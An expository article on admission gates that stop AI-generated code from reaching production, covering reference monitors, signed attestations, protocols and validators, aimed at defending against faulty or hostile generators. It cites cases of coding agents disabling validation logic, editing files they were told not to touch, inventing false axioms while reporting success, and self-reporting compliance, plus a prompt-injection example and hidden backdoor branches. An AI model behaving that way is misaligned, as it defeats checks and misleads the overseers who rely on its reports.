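# Admission control for machine-generated code: refusing code that has not passed its required checks

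## What an admission gate is and what it must do

An admission gate blocks any code from entering production, the live system that serves real users, unless it comes with proof that it has passed a defined set of checks. Software teams have had the parts of such a gate for decades: automated tests, code review, and rules about who may release what. Gates matter more now because language models, and the coding agents built on them, write a large share of new code, and a program can go from a request in English to a running service without anyone reading it.

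### One change on its way to production

Suppose a company runs a service that scores transactions for fraud, and a coding agent has just rewritten part of the scoring. The agent commits the change to the company's source code repository and asks to merge it into the main branch, the version from which the company builds its releases. The repository can refuse the merge. Refusing at this point causes little disruption because the change exists only as text. However, a check at this point can examine only that text, and most services also depend on libraries that other people wrote and that are added later.

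A build system fetches the libraries the code uses, compiles the code and packs the result into a container image, a bundle of the program and the files it needs to run. The build system can refuse to produce the image or to publish it to the store from which the company's machines fetch images.

The next stage is deployment, when an orchestrator, the software that starts and stops services across many machines, receives a request to run the image and can refuse it. This is the last point where a refusal keeps the code from running at all, and Google placed its own internal deployment check here. A check at this stage also catches images that bypassed the earlier checks, such as one that an engineer built on a laptop and pushed straight to the image store.

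Once the service is running, a refusal can only stop single actions, such as a connection to an unfamiliar address or a write to a file outside the service's own directory. In *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects*, Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler (2026) describe a generated disk driver that receives a request to write at disk address 100 but issues the write at address 200. Address 200 is legal and the data come from the right place in memory, so the write passes ordinary permission checks, and a test suite that never tried that address would have passed the driver. Only a component that still holds the original request and compares it with the command can stop the write, which cannot be undone afterwards. Hu and colleagues want generated code only to propose such actions and a fixed, handwritten mediator to control them all. Their position paper reports no implementation or measurements,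 but the example shows that a decision about a whole program can miss a single wrong action.

An admission gate in the strict sense decides at merge, build or deployment. Run-time control deals with whatever the gate let through.

### The parts and their names

The *generator* is the model, agent or program that writes the code, and a *candidate* is code it has submitted that the gate has not yet admitted. A *validator* is a program that checks the candidate against a *protocol*, which here means a versioned set of machine-checkable requirements. The validator reports a verdict and the gate acts on it. Many companies have good validators but no gate, so nothing stops a failed candidate from shipping.

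*Protocol-Driven Development* (He and Yu, 2026) defines validation as a function of the candidate and the protocol. The function returns either evidence, when the validator establishes that the candidate satisfies the protocol, or an empty value, when admission fails. A validator that crashes or times out has produced no evidence, so the candidate stays out. Engineers call this *failing closed*, and it is easy to get wrong. For example, a deployment script that treats "no failures reported" as a pass will admit everything whenever the test server is down.

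The verdict must also apply to a specific object. The agent writes source code, but what runs is an *artifact*, the object built from that code, such as a binary or a container image. A *digest* identifies the artifact by a short string that a cryptographic hash function computes from its exact bytes. If the hash function is sound, nobody knows a practical way to make a second artifact with the same digest. A *digital signature* is a value that the holder of a secret key computes from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the secret key's holder signed the message and that nobody has altered it since.

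Together, these form an *attestation*, a signed statement that a named party makes about an artifact identified by its digest. For the fraud scorer, one attestation might state that a particular validator ran version 4 of the protocol on the image with a given digest, and that the image passed. The signature establishes who made the statement but not whether it is true, so a validator with a bug can sign wrong verdicts that look valid.

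That is why it matters which components the gate relies on. The *trusted computing base* is the set of components whose failure would break the gate's guarantee. It includes the validators, the build system, the signing keys, the deployment check and the accounts that can edit the protocol. It excludes the generator and the prompt. In He and Yu's design, natural language can start the work but does not determine whether the code is admitted.

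### Three requirements from 1972

The standard for judging an admission gate comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the United States Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them would write their own programs on it. The study proposed a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. The reference monitor must always be invoked, must be tamper-proof, and must be small enough to analyze and test completely.

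The requirements for a reference monitor also apply to a code gate, because in both cases the operator has to run programs whose authors they can't vouch for. The main difference is that a reference monitor decides whether to allow each access while a program runs, whereas a code gate typically decides once per artifact.

The gate must be **always invoked**, meaning that no route into production avoids it, a property known as *complete mediation*. The routes that avoid it are usually outside the official pipeline, where people forget them. They include an administrator's direct login to a server, a start-up script that downloads code after the image has passed the gate, and a plug-in folder that the service reads while running. Anderson held that if the check is suspended for some group of programs, those programs are part of the security apparatus and must meet its requirements. By that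 reasoning, a deployment tool with a standing exemption from the gate is part of the trusted computing base, even if nobody has listed it there. So is the *emergency override*, the logged procedure that lets a team deploy code in a crisis without passing the gate.

The gate must be **tamper-proof**, meaning that the generator must have no way to change the protocol, the validators, the recorded verdicts or the keys. Many teams keep their tests and build settings in the same repository as the code, so an agent with write access to that repository can edit a test that its code fails. Teams can prevent this by keeping the protocol and the validator's settings where the generator can't write, and by requiring separate approval for changes to them. Testing a candidate also means running it, so the process that runs the tests should not hold the key that signs the result.

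Anderson wanted the checking mechanism to be small enough to examine completely, because attacking a system could not show that it was secure. Teams of hired attackers could reveal flaws, but if a team failed to get in, the system's security remained unknown. His cautionary example was the Honeywell HIS 635 running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but much of the operating system ran with that check switched off, which broke the rule that the check must always be invoked. If the operating system itself was counted as the checking mechanism, the mechanism had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to analyse in full.

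Code gates do badly on this last requirement. A modern compiler alone is bigger than GCOS III was, and a typical gate depends on a compiler, a test framework and several analysis tools. Designers can keep the final decision small by giving it to a program that checks signatures, compares digests and looks up a policy. A careful team might verify that program completely, but the attestations it reads are only as good as the large tools that produced them, so a small deployment check solves only part of the problem.

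The concept also has limits. Anderson assumed that the system had already identified each user correctly, and left physical security and faulty hardware to other measures. An admission gate for code similarly depends on correctly identifying who holds each key. If a validator's key is stolen, the gate will work as designed and still admit whatever the thief signs.

### Three things that resemble a gate

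Developers often tell a coding agent to run every test before committing, or never to touch a certain table in the database. Such instructions are worth giving, but they work only if the agent complies. *IACDM* (Moreira, 2026), which describes a staged method for AI-assisted development, puts the gate in a program outside the model, so the agent can request the next stage but can't grant it to itself. One version of the tool lost that outside enforcement, after which the model began reporting its own compliance, and the build was withdrawn. Moreira presents this as a single uncontrolled observation, so it is weak evidence about models in general. The case for an outside gate doesn't depend on it, because an operator can trust a model's report of its own compliance only as far as they trust the model, and that trust has not yet been established.

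A scanner that only reports is easier to mistake for a gate, because it may run exactly the same checks. It searches the code for known weaknesses and puts its findings on a dashboard. If the code still ships when everyone ignores a finding, the tool is a scanner. Teams can make it part of a gate by having merge or deployment depend on its result, but they then have to deal with its mistakes, including *false rejections*, where it blocks code that was fine.

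Access control over deployment checks who is giving the order. It lets an engineer with the right permissions, or an agent using that engineer's credentials, deploy an image that nobody has tested. An admission gate checks what is known about the artifact, so it would refuse an untested image whoever submitted it. Deployment still needs access control, because without it anyone could rewrite the gate's policy.

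### Why generated code needs one

Everything so far would also apply to code that people write by hand, and a gate that ignores authorship should treat both alike. But machine generation has strengthened the case for building a gate, most visibly by increasing the amount of code.

AI generated 75% of new code at Google by April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving it, according to Pichai (2026) in *Cloud Next '26*. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) gives 25% for 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) attributes more than 80% of the code the company merged in May to its model Claude, up from low single digits before February 2025. Both companies are reporting on themselves, and both sell the models in question. Their figures aren't comparable, because Anthropic counts lines merged to production that it can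 trace to Claude, and thinks this method undercounts, while Pichai gives no method. In an interview covered by Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'*, he has since called the percentage no longer meaningful because AI now touches nearly every line.

AI has written a smaller share of code outside the leading laboratories. Fortune (2026) cites an April 2025 figure of about 30% for Microsoft, and a study in *Science* that found AI had written about 29% of Python functions by US authors on GitHub, the largest host of source code. Both figures are old for this field. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* reports that agents were starting over 40% of the requests to merge a change on GitHub by September 2026, up from 17% in March.

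The amount of code arriving at a gate matters more than the share written by machines. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware reports that monthly commits on GitHub rose from 1.4 billion in April to 7.4 billion in September. Its claim of a sixfold rise in a year is shaky, because that implies over a billion commits in one month of 2025, and Anthropic puts the total for all of 2025 at roughly a billion. Human reviewers can't increase their reading at that rate, and *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) already finds review times rising at firms that adopt coding agents.

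Cheap regeneration adds a different difficulty. He and Yu describe development as a search in which the generator produces one candidate after another until one satisfies the protocol. They also point out that the same prompt can yield different dependencies, resource use and failures from one model or setting to the next. Each regenerated version is therefore a new candidate, and the old verdict says nothing about it. The search also puts pressure on a gate that sometimes errs. Let *p* be the chance of a *false admission*, that is, of letting in a candidate that the gate should refuse. If a generator submits *n* bad candidates and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets in is

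1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of getting through and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 gets through is about 39%. Real attempts are not independent. A generator that keeps making the same mistake will keep being refused, but one that adjusts to the reasons for each refusal may get through sooner than this estimate suggests.

How much this matters depends on what one assumes about the generator. The mildest assumption is that it makes mistakes. Moreira recounts a March 2025 scan in which the security researcher Matt Palmer examined 1,645 applications built with Lovable, a service that generates web applications from plain descriptions. Of these, 170 exposed sensitive data because the database rules about which user may read which rows were wrong or missing. The platform also contributed to the problem by leaving those rules to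 customers, most of whom lacked the expertise to write them. Palmer found the flaws with an automated script. A gate that ran a similar script before deployment could have kept those applications offline until someone fixed them.

Even a sound generator can be manipulated through its inputs. Coding agents read bug reports, web pages and the documentation of other people's libraries, and an attacker can plant instructions in any of these, which is called *prompt injection*. The agent working on the fraud scorer might read a bug report containing an instruction to send a copy of each transaction to an outside address. The resulting code could still be tidy and pass every test of the scoring.

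The most pessimistic assumption is that the generator is adversarial, through a compromised provider or poisoned training data. Hu and colleagues assume such a component can compute anything, misreport whatever it is asked, and hide a forbidden action behind a branch that no test reaches. In the fraud scorer, that branch could mark every transaction from one account number as clean. More tests find more ordinary mistakes, because those occur regardless of what the tests cover, but another thousand random transactions will almost certainly miss a flaw deliberately confined to that one account.

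An operator usually can't tell which of these generators it has. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, faced the same uncertainty about people and used the term "malicious user" to avoid arguing over whether someone was a foreign agent or merely disgruntled, since the defence had to hold either way. Hu and colleagues go further and conclude that when effects are irreversible and the generator may be hostile, no check before running is enough unless proof covers the whole stack down to the machine. That is persuasive for a disk driver. With a fraud scorer, staff can usually reverse a wrongly blocked payment, so an operator might reasonably accept more risk at admission. The exception is the code that handles customers' data, because nobody can recall a leaked record.

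## Writing the requirements that code must satisfy

An operator who has decided how much risk to accept must still write that decision in a form a program can check. Ordinary requirements are rarely precise enough for this. He and Yu give the example of a service that should create a user account, or return the existing record if there already is one. Any engineer would understand this requirement, but it doesn't specify which fields a request needs, what makes two users the same person, how often the service may write to the database, or whether it may contact other systems. Two generators could produce code that differs on all these points and still follows the instruction.

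Turning the sentence into a formula removes some of the ambiguity but can introduce new mistakes. He and Yu first write idempotence, the property that repeating an operation changes nothing further, as *f*(*f*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*). That works when a function's output can serve as its next input, as with a function that strips spaces from text. It doesn't fit the account service, which takes a request and returns a record. Their worked example uses a better version that includes the state of the database, *s*:

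if *f*(*x*, *s*) = (*y*, *s*′), then *f*(*x*, *s*′) = (*y*, *s*′).

Sending request *x* a second time must return the same response *y* and leave the database as it was. Even this requirement may exclude more than its author wanted, because it rules out a service that answers "created" the first time and "already exists" the second.

### A protocol as a set of acceptable programs

In Protocol-Driven Development, which He and Yu proposed in May 2026, a team maintains the protocol and treats the code as replaceable. A protocol has three parts,

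*P* = (*S*, *B*, *O*),

each of which is a set of invariants, conditions that must always hold. The structural invariants *S* fix the form of what goes in and out: fields, types, error messages and version rules. The behavioural invariants *B* are statements about what the component does that must be true for every valid input and every permitted state. The operational invariants *O* limit what the component may use while it works, such as network connections, files, libraries, memory and time. A team usually writes *O* as a *capability manifest*, a list of the access and resources a component is allowed.

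The admissible set is the set of all programs that satisfy the protocol. If Adm(*S*) is the set of programs that satisfy the structural invariants, and likewise for the other two, then

Adm(*P*) = Adm(*S*) ∩ Adm(*B*) ∩ Adm(*O*).

Because the set is an intersection, a candidate that fails one part can't make up for it by doing well in another. For example, a scorer that opens a forbidden connection is excluded however accurate it is. He and Yu define compliance by what is observable from outside, so a Python service and a Rust service can both belong to the set if everything observed about them under the protocol is acceptable.

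### The fraud scorer's protocol, clause by clause

He and Yu's appendix contains a small protocol for a fraud-scoring service. The service receives a transaction, looks up facts about the account in a *feature store* (a database of prepared inputs for scoring models), and returns a risk score and a decision. The table pairs each clause with a faulty candidate that satisfies every other clause. In the table, the conditions on scores apply only when the service returns a score, since the protocol also allows error responses.

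| Clause | Requirement | Faulty candidate that only this clause refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Request schema | Transaction ID, account ID and a non-negative amount in whole cents; merchant country is optional | Rejects every request that omits the merchant country |
| Response schema | Transaction ID, a risk score from 0 to 1, and "approve", "review" or "decline"; or one of two named errors | Returns "hold" as its decision |
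| Determinism | The same request gets the same score | Adds random jitter too small to change the order of any two amounts |
| Score range | The score lies between 0 and 1 | None, because the response schema already requires this |
| Amount and risk | With all else equal, a larger amount never lowers the score | Scores payments above $10,000 as safer because it assumes they are business purchases |
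| Invalid requests | A missing required field produces an "invalid request" error | Approves a transaction that has no account ID |
| Network | Only the feature store, on one port | Sends a copy of each transaction to an outside address |
| Files | No reads and no writes | Writes each request to a log on disk |
| Libraries | Two named libraries only | Adds a third library to format dates |
| Latency | 95th percentile of at most 75 milliseconds | Takes 200 milliseconds on one request in ten |
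| Memory | At most 256 MB | Keeps every past request in memory |
| Feature-store calls | At most one per request | Makes two calls and still answers in time |
| Credentials | Only the feature store's access token | Reads the payment database's password but never uses it |
| Background work | None | Leaves a clean-up task running after it has answered |

The duplicated score-range clause may still be useful because He and Yu's example uses separate validators for the schema and the behavioural properties, and one might catch an error that the other misses.

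Some clauses need tighter wording before anyone can apply them fairly. The determinism clause requires a repeated request to get the same score, but the score depends on the feature store, whose contents change as customers spend money. A sound candidate could fail if the store updated between two test calls, so the clause should require the same score only when both the request and the store's contents are the same. The latency clause allows 5% of requests to take any length of time, so a candidate that hangs for ten seconds on one request in fifty would pass. It also doesn't specify a request rate, and a service that meets the limit at ten requests a second may miss it at a thousand.

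More seriously, no clause requires the service to catch fraud. A candidate could satisfy the whole table by giving every valid request a score of 0 and approving it. It would be deterministic, and its score would never fall as the amount rises because the score would be constant. The protocol also doesn't connect the decision to the score, so another candidate could score a payment at 0.99 and still approve it.

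The same gap affects the hidden branch described earlier, which marks every transaction from one account as clean. Tests would probably miss this branch, and the protocol doesn't forbid it. The rule about amounts compares only requests that are identical except for the amount, so it never compares one account with another. Under this protocol, even a validator that tried every possible request would correctly admit the candidate.

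He and Yu offer the appendix as a minimal illustration, and they mention regression checks, which could include known frauds, in their longer description of the service. A team could close the main gaps with three more clauses. The first would require the candidate to catch a stated share of past frauds, without too many false alarms, on records never shown to the generator. The second would require the decision to follow from the score by fixed thresholds. The third would require the same score for any two accounts with identical data in the feature store. This would put the hidden branch outside the admissible set, although a validator would still have to find it.

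### What the admission theorem guarantees

He and Yu's main theorem assumes that the validator is *sound*, meaning that it returns evidence only for candidates that satisfy the protocol. It also assumes that the evidence cryptographically identifies the protocol, the candidate, the validator and the result. Under these assumptions, if the validator returns evidence for a candidate *c* under protocol *P*, then *c* belongs to Adm(*P*), and nobody can present that evidence as a verdict on a different candidate or protocol without breaking the cryptography.

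Because the validator is sound and returned evidence, *c* satisfies *P* and so belongs to Adm(*P*), which is defined as the set of candidates that satisfy *P*. The claim about misuse follows from the assumption that the evidence identifies all four items. The theorem follows almost directly from its definitions, so its practical value depends on whether a real gate can meet the assumptions. It also does not rule out false rejections, because a validator that rejects every candidate is still sound.

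Soundness is hard to achieve for the behavioural clauses. "A larger amount never lowers the score" covers every pair of matching requests, so a validator that tests a sample of pairs can disprove it but can't prove it. He and Yu's example record relies on 5,000 generated cases for these clauses, so strictly speaking the theorem doesn't cover their example. To meet the soundness assumption, a team would need a proof, or a clause narrow enough to check exhaustively. Limits on latency and memory pose a different problem, because a validator can only measure latency and memory use under a particular load.

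The binding assumption depends on digests and signatures, which must cover the protocol as well as the artifact. Suppose version 1 of the fraud protocol allowed two feature-store calls and version 2 allows one. If the evidence identified only the component and the image, a candidate that had passed version 1 could be admitted under version 2.

He and Yu add that the guarantee fails if the protocol omits a relevant property. Strictly, the theorem still holds, because the scorer that approves everything belongs to the admissible set and a sound validator would be right to issue evidence for it. But satisfying the protocol no longer ensures that the code does what the company needs, and no improvement to the validator can fix that.

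*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) separates the question of whether a checker is sound relative to a formal requirement from the question of whether that requirement captures the informal one. Tan's framework records who approved a formal version of a requirement, but treats the approval as a decision, not as proof that the version is faithful. In practice, this means keeping the plain-language requirement next to each clause, so that a reviewer can see what the clause "risk never falls as the amount rises" was supposed to achieve and notice that the clause alone doesn't achieve it.

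Tan also applied the framework to the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing. An AI-written program that generated the part's geometry passed all 23 of its automatic checks on the first attempt. The later stress calculations, which divide the part into a mesh of small pieces, produced favourable numbers. However, the criteria, fixed in advance, required evidence that a finer mesh would not change the answer much. That evidence was insufficient, so the workflow did not count the result as a pass, and the decision went to an engineer. This was one case run by the author, so it does not show how often the checks err. It does illustrate why a protocol should state what must happen when a number looks good but the evidence behind it is incomplete.

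### Tightening, loosening and replacing

Protocols change, and He and Yu describe one kind of change precisely. A protocol *P*′ *refines* *P* if it keeps every constraint in *P* and adds others. Anything that satisfies *P*′ then also satisfies *P*, so

Adm(*P*′) ⊆ Adm(*P*).

Adding constraints can never make an inadmissible candidate admissible. It can exclude good candidates, including the version already in production, or even every candidate. If the protocol allows one feature-store lookup but every scorer needs at least two to reach a new accuracy target, no candidate is admissible and the generator will search forever.

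The text of a change to a protocol is a poor guide to whether the change tightens or loosens it, which makes it hard to review only the changes that loosen it. Adding a line to the list of permitted network addresses loosens the protocol. So does adding a condition on when a property applies, because the property then covers fewer cases. Making the merchant country a required field neither tightens nor loosens the protocol, although it looks like tightening. The old protocol refuses a candidate that rejects requests without a country, while the new one refuses a candidate that accepts them. Neither admissible set contains the other, so the team has in effect written a new protocol.

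The benefit He and Yu expect from this is *substitutability*. If two implementations satisfy the same protocol, a team can replace one with the other without harming any client that relies only on the protocol's guarantees. The team could then regenerate a component whenever a better model appears, as long as the new version passes validation.

The condition on clients is demanding. Suppose another team has noticed that ordinary purchases always score below 0.3 and has built an alert that fires at 0.7. A regenerated scorer that puts everything between 0.4 and 0.6 could satisfy the protocol, and the alert would never fire. By He and Yu's definition, the alert relied on an accident of the old version. But under the appendix protocol, a client that expects the score to reflect fraud at all is also relying on an accident. The safety of a substitution depends on how complete the protocol is, and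 with this one, a team could replace a good scorer with the one that approves everything and the theorem would still count every obligation as preserved.

### Keeping the generator away from the protocol

A tamper-proof gate keeps the protocol out of the generator's reach, which is useful even when the generator isn't hostile. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of failures by coding agents, describes an agent that dealt with a type error by silently commenting out the validation logic that raised it. Another agent, explicitly told not to modify existing code, changed core configuration files, and the system then failed to start.

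He and Yu require the team to seal the protocol before generation begins, and any later change needs a new version and renewed agreement with the components that depend on it. The sealed protocol also lists the approved validators and their versions, so switching to a more lenient test tool counts as a change to the protocol. This is the right rule, but the generator must be prevented from breaking it.

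Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, illustrate the difference between asking an agent to follow a rule and enforcing it. Their agent wrote machine-checked proofs about a widely used cryptographic library. An early version of the system had three rules: don't change the specification under proof, don't invent new axioms (statements accepted without proof), and don't break neighbouring modules. A program enforced the first rule, and the other two were only written in the agent's prompt. After 451 rounds of work, the agent reported success on 97.1% of the library. The specification rule had held throughout, but a manual audit found that 11 proofs rested on axioms the agent had invented, all but one of them false for some inputs, and that 5 others had broken neighbouring modules.

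The comparison isn't controlled, since the three rules may not have been equally tempting to break, and an enforced rule is almost guaranteed to hold. Lack of ability wasn't the main problem, because the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 properties in a fresh session for $45. Sun and colleagues traced the inventions to long-running sessions in which the agent's work had degraded, and they now enforce the other two rules by program too.

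*Choir* (2026) describes a design that a code gate could copy. Strangers, using whatever models they like, submit machine-checked mathematics to a shared repository. The gate reruns every check itself and takes the rules from the merge base, the last version that the submission and the main branch have in common, so a contributor who edits the rules in a submission is still subject to the old ones. A separate check confirms that the statements being proved have not changed. The fraud scorer's repository could do the same by judging each change against the protocol as it stood before that change.

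*TLA-Verus* (2026) deals with an agent that would normally have administrator rights and could merge its own work. The design confines the agent to a sandbox and gives a separate gatekeeper ownership of the record of verdicts. The agent can read that record and ask why a merge would fail, but it can't write to the record or approve its own work. Read access helps an honest agent fix its mistakes, but it also lets a dishonest one learn exactly which rules it still has to get around.

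A program can detect some kinds of loosening, too. The gate in *Assay* (2026) blocks a merge if fewer tests ran than in earlier evidence covering the same code, unless a human has approved the drop. This catches deleted tests but not tests rewritten to check less. More broadly, *Assay* acknowledges that its gate ensures the evidence is fresh, signed and independently reviewed, but not that it is sufficient.

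This leaves open who should write the protocol. He and Yu allow the author to be a person, a program or both, but admit that machine-written protocols raise unsolved problems of quality and trust. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested language models on writing formal specifications from a plain-language requirement and source code that was sometimes wrong. When the code was wrong, the models could produce specifications that were too weak, followed the faulty code, or failed to expose the mismatch, and advanced prompting did not fully fix this. A team that wants a model's help should therefore have it draft the protocol from the requirement before any candidate code exists, and have a person approve the draft.

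### What would count against Protocol-Driven Development

He and Yu report no implementation or measurements of the method. Their OpenKedge prototype, described in *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026), controls the changes that agents make to running cloud infrastructure but does not check generated code against a protocol. The case for Protocol-Driven Development therefore rests on argument and on the track record of its much older components, such as schemas and property tests.

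To their credit, He and Yu list the findings that would count against them. They propose generating the same components under three regimes (prose requirements, prose with tests, and full protocols) and comparing the results. The method would be in trouble if:

- implementations written to a protocol varied as much as those written to prose or tests;
- small changes of model, prompt or programming language often produced candidates that could not pass, or that needed extensive manual repair;
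- admitted implementations turned out not to be interchangeable, even for clients that relied only on the protocol;
- validation added large costs without improving the quality of what got in;
- candidates with forbidden network access, hidden file writes or unapproved libraries passed about as often as they do in pipelines that only run tests;
- monitoring missed observable violations after deployment, or the records were too incomplete for an auditor to reconstruct a decision.

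These tests are fair, but none directly measures whether an admitted program does what its owner wanted. Scorers that approve everything would do well on these tests, because they would vary little, be easy to regenerate and be perfectly interchangeable. An evaluation should also have people who haven't seen the protocol judge the admitted programs against the original requirement.

### A gate stack in use

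Chen and Cheng (2026), in *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development*, describe a system that somebody has built and used. Their starting point is the architect Christopher Alexander's view that designers can't perceive good fit directly and can only notice particular failures, which he called misfits. The gate accordingly works from a list of known misfits. If *M* is the list and *m*(*a*) equals 1 when artifact *a* exhibits misfit *m*, then *a* fits when

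*m*(*a*) = 0 for every *m* in *M*.

Chen and Cheng claim nothing about faults outside the list. They also distinguish the full list from the part that a given run evaluated, because a checker that finds no files to scan reports no violations. A run supports the full claim only if every check on the list ran. Their gate runner records skipped gates as skipped rather than passed.

The system they built manages projects for software teams. Claude models write the server code from 64 specifications, and the code must pass 28 blocking gates. One gate checks the specifications themselves against 39 rules. Another runs the tests under two configurations, one with a real database. Eighteen compare the code and tests for each feature with its specification, for example by following a field through every layer to confirm that no layer drops it. Seven look for inconsistencies across larger units of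 the program. The last applies 188 rules, mostly about the team's conventions.

All the gates are ordinary programs, and no language model contributes to a verdict. Chen and Cheng argue that an automatic repair loop needs gates like these, because an agent can't tell whether it is making progress if the same code passes on one run and fails on the next. If the number of violations doesn't fall for three rounds, the loop stops and calls a human. Three language models from different vendors can also review whether the code follows the specification, but their findings are only advisory.

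One of Chen and Cheng's 188 rules forbids the core business code to read the system clock directly, so that tests give the same result each time. He and Yu would state determinism as a property of every possible request, which expresses the goal well but is hard to establish. Chen and Cheng's rule bans only one common cause of non-determinism, but a program can check it completely by reading the source. A candidate that used a random number generator would comply with this rule but violate He and Yu's clause. A team could reasonably use both, stating its goal as a broad property and using narrow rules to refuse code that violates it in known ways.

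The model may draft changes to the rules, but only a human may accept them. A guard blocks the model from writing to the gates' verdicts. The rule documents are less protected, because the model can edit them and the system relies on consistency checks to flag copies that disagree. If the model rewrote every copy consistently, those checks might miss the change, though it would have no official standing. When a defect gets past the gates, the team must add a check, repair one, or record a ruling that something else covers that kind of defect. When a gate refuses good code, the team fixes the gate rather than changing the code.

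In the latest rebuild of each of the system's four main parts, the code passed every blocking gate and about 1,300 generated tests. Between 1 March and 16 August 2026, the rule-checking gate ran 5,807 times and logged 216,148 violations. Most of these were repeats, because each run reports a fault again until someone fixes it, and there were 1,748 distinct combinations of rule and file. Six of the eight rules with the most combinations concern local conventions for writing tests, so the figures are better evidence that models ignore such conventions than that the gates stopped dangerous code. Chen and Cheng found that models repeatedly broke rules given only in prompts and that the matching gates caught the violations, but they ran no controlled comparison. They do not report how often the gates wrongly admitted or rejected code.

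The project also shows how much text and code a detailed protocol can require. The specifications run to about 40,000 lines, against 24,000 lines of production code, although Chen and Cheng estimate that only about 27% of the specification text required much human judgment. The checking scripts and their own tests add around 130,000 lines. That is far from Anderson's ideal of a mechanism small enough to analyse completely, and the checkers did go wrong. Audits found gates that passed only because the set of files they scanned had silently shrunk. The evidence comes from a single project whose rules, specifications and final judgments came mainly from one person. Chen and Cheng have not released the system, and Chen's company sells training in these methods.

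They acknowledge that the weakest part of their process is that the same model writes both the program and the tests from the same specification. The gates check mainly that each required scenario has a test of the right form. If the model misreads a business rule the same way in both, the program can pass its tests and still be wrong.

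## Testing and analysing a candidate

A pipeline normally runs its fastest checks first, so that it doesn't spend hours testing a candidate that a compiler would have rejected in a minute. He and Yu's example record for the fraud scorer shows a candidate that passed three validators. The schema check passed, 5,000 generated cases produced no counterexample, and a monitor measured a 95th-percentile latency of 61 milliseconds and found no file writes and no forbidden connections. The value of such a record depends on how likely a bad candidate would have been to fail the same checks.

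### Compiling and checking the schema

Code that compiles is well formed, and in a language that checks types, its parts also have compatible types. A schema check sends the candidate some requests and compares the form of the replies with the protocol. It would refuse the scorer that returns "hold" as its decision, but only if one of the requests triggered that reply.

The compiler stops more bad candidates in some projects than in others. *LLVM-Bench* (2026) tested language models on faults in LLVM, a large collection of compiler software. Only about 36% of the incorrect patches (proposed changes to existing code) could be applied to the source, and fewer than 18% compiled. On short, self-contained tasks, the compiler stops almost nothing. Veracode, which sells code-scanning tools, reports in *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) that models produced valid syntax nearly 100%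 of the time in its tests.

Neither check considers whether an answer is right. The scorer that approves everything would compile, and all its replies would have the correct form.

### Static analysis

*Static analysis* examines code without running it. Simple rules match patterns, such as a call to a banned function. More elaborate ones trace data through the program, for example to check whether user input can reach a database command without being cleaned. An analyser can examine branches that no test reaches, and it often finishes in minutes.

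A pass means the tool found none of the patterns it looks for. For a narrow rule, that can be strong evidence. For example, the fraud protocol permits two libraries, and a short script can read the import statements and refuse code that imports any other. Code that assembles a library's name while running could still evade this check. Broader questions are harder, because no program can decide for every other program whether it will ever do a particular thing. In practice, analysers miss some flaws and raise false alarms, which people must investigate.

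Deliberately hidden code is especially hard for simple static rules to detect. In *ROSA*, Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues (2025) tested Stringer, a static tool that looks for suspicious fixed strings, on 17 programs with *backdoors*, hidden features that give access to anyone who knows a secret input. Stringer found 4 of the 17 backdoors and left an average of 308 strings for a person to inspect.

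The most widely quoted figures on the security of generated code also come from static analysis. Veracode wrote 80 code-completion tasks with a known potential for security flaws and judged the results with its own static analyser. According to its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), models produced secure code on 56% of tasks on average, compared with 55% in the first report. The best model, GPT-5.5, reached 68%.

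Veracode chose tasks where a flaw was likely, so its results do not show that 44% of all generated code is vulnerable. It also tested the models without security instructions, tools or review. Any flaw its analyser can't detect counts as a pass, and any false alarm counts as a failure. Large, medium and small models averaged 53%, 51% and 51%, all below the overall 56%, so the overall average presumably covers a different set of models from the averages by size.

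The differences between types of flaw can help a team building a gate decide which rules to enable first. Models passed 83% of the tasks on SQL injection, where an attacker's input runs as a database command. They passed only 15% of those on cross-site scripting, where an attacker's code runs in another user's browser, and 12% of those on log injection, where input can forge entries in a log. Veracode suggests that models can learn some defences as repeatable patterns, while others depend on how data moves through a particular application. The team should try the rules on code with known flaws before relying on them.

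### Example tests and their mistakes

An *example test* runs the candidate on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected answer. It usually takes few resources to run, but whoever writes it has to work out the right answer. A pass shows that the candidate handled that input correctly under the test's conditions, which is why He and Yu call tests "partial witnesses".

The expected answer can be wrong, or stricter than the requirement. Some of the best evidence on this comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the fix, and its patch counts as correct if it passes tests the model cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs.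 At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or the description for 59.4% of the 138, so at least 16% of the full set is faulty.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned, so a correct patch that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. For example, one original change fixed three faults in a mathematical function, and its tests checked all three, but the description given to the model mentioned only one.

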